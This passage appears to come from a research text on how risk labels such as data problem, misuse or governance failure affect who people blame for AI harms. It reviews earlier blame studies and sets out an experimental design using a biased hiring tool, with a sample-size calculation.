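None of these studies changed the label on a risk while keeping the facts the same. Carro and Lagnado changed what the user and the AI did. They also changed the wording, since only the story in which Brown orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user". That phrase could partly explain his higher ratings, although what he did is probably the main reason. The survey about surgical robots also changed the scenario. The experts rated different risks rather than one risk under different names.

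Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing how a category shifts responsibility. Between the first two phases, they kept the participants and the stories the same and changed only the AI's legal status, which removed it from the parties that participants could blame. Some participants then moved more blame to the victim or the user than they would have by scaling up their remaining shares proportionally. But the legal status categorized the AI, not the kind of risk, and removing the AI forced everyone who had blamed it to change their answers.

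A direct test would need one story that fits several labels. The hiring tool that ranked applicants with career breaks near the bottom would work if it had all of these faults at once: biased training data, misread dates, use for jobs that the instructions exclude, and rankings that nobody checks. Four groups would read the same story with a different last sentence, in which investigators classified the incident as a data problem, a robustness failure, misuse or a governance failure. A fifth group would read the story without a classification.

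Participants would then rate the developer, the employer, the recruiter and the regulator on four questions: who caused the harm, who should have prevented it, who deserves blame, and who should pay. A label might affect the answers about blame but not those about payment, and a single question about "responsibility" would not show the difference.

Participants might also treat the label as evidence. If they read that investigators chose "misuse", they may assume that the investigators knew something more about the employer. To test this, the researchers could tell some participants that all four labels fitted and that a clerk had picked one at random. If the ratings still differed by label, the wording itself would be affecting them. The researchers should also ask participants what they believe happened, since one of the mock jurors supported a new verdict with a fact that was not in the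 story.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Ratings from 0 to 100 in Carro and Lagnado's studies often had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of about 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / *d*²

people. That is about 140 per group for a difference of ten points, or 700 people for the five groups. For a difference of five points, it is about 565 per group and more than 2,800 in total. Groups of around 54, like those that read the three versions of the bank story, would reliably reveal only differences of about 16 points. That was enough to detect the 31-point effect of the user's order, but it could easily miss the effect of a label.

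Another group should read a story with the same label but different facts, for instance one in which the employer followed the instructions. The researchers could then compare the effect of the facts with that of the label. If changing the employer's conduct moved its rating by 30 points and changing the label moved it by three, the facts would matter much more. The researchers could also give some participants only a short news report, because a label may have more influence when people know little else.

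Researchers could test how officials respond to a label, which the public's ratings would not show, by giving regulators' staff the same complaint from a rejected applicant under different labels. They could then ask the staff which company they would contact first and what records they would request.
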